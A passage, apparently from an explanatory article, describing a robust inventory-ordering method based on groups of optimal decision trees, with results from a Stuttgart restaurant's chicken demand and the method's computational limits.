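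The method raises the tolerance until no order can meet the target under every tree in the set. If a third tree grouped tomorrow with days of 20, 40 and 60, the cheapest order would cost 20, so the tolerance would have to stay just below the level that admits that tree. The method returns an order and a measure of how far from optimal a tree can be before the order might miss its target.

The program does not need to list all the trees, because a tree affects the order only through the past days that share tomorrow's leaf. The program starts with the best tree's leaf and finds an order. It then searches for the most accurate tree whose leaf would make that order miss the target, adds that leaf to its list, and repeats. For one day in the restaurant data, 26,939 groups of past days were possible within the final tolerance, and the program needed only five of them.

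Bonasera and Pisinger tested the method with trees of depth three on 153 days of chicken demand at a Stuttgart restaurant. They compared it with the cheapest order for the best tree's leaf.

| | Best tree only | Robust order |
|---|---|---|
| Average order | 34.9 | 36.9 |
| Average cost | 13.9 | 13.8 |
| Average cost on the worst 10% of days | 55.9 | 51.3 |
| Days when the chicken ran out | 28.8% | 21.6% |
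| Days when the cost met the target | 81% | 81% |

The difference in average cost could easily be due to chance. The reduction in the worst costs was more reliable, with a 95% interval of 1.8 to 8.0. The extra loss of accuracy an order could tolerate rose by 17.6% on average. Part of the benefit may come from ordering more when shortages cost three times as much as leftovers. The experiment also used each day's actual weather, which a manager would have to forecast.

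The method does not produce a single tree to read, and each new day needs its own calculation. On the first test day, the best tree suggested ordering 32 portions, while the robust order was 36.2. The program could explain the increase by showing the other groups of past days that raised the order. The method cannot yet handle larger problems. In tests with trees of depth four, two features and 200 cases, no run finished within the memory limit, mostly because finding the best tree was already too hard. The guarantee covers only trees of the chosen depth on the data at hand, so the order can still miss its target if demand changes after the data end.
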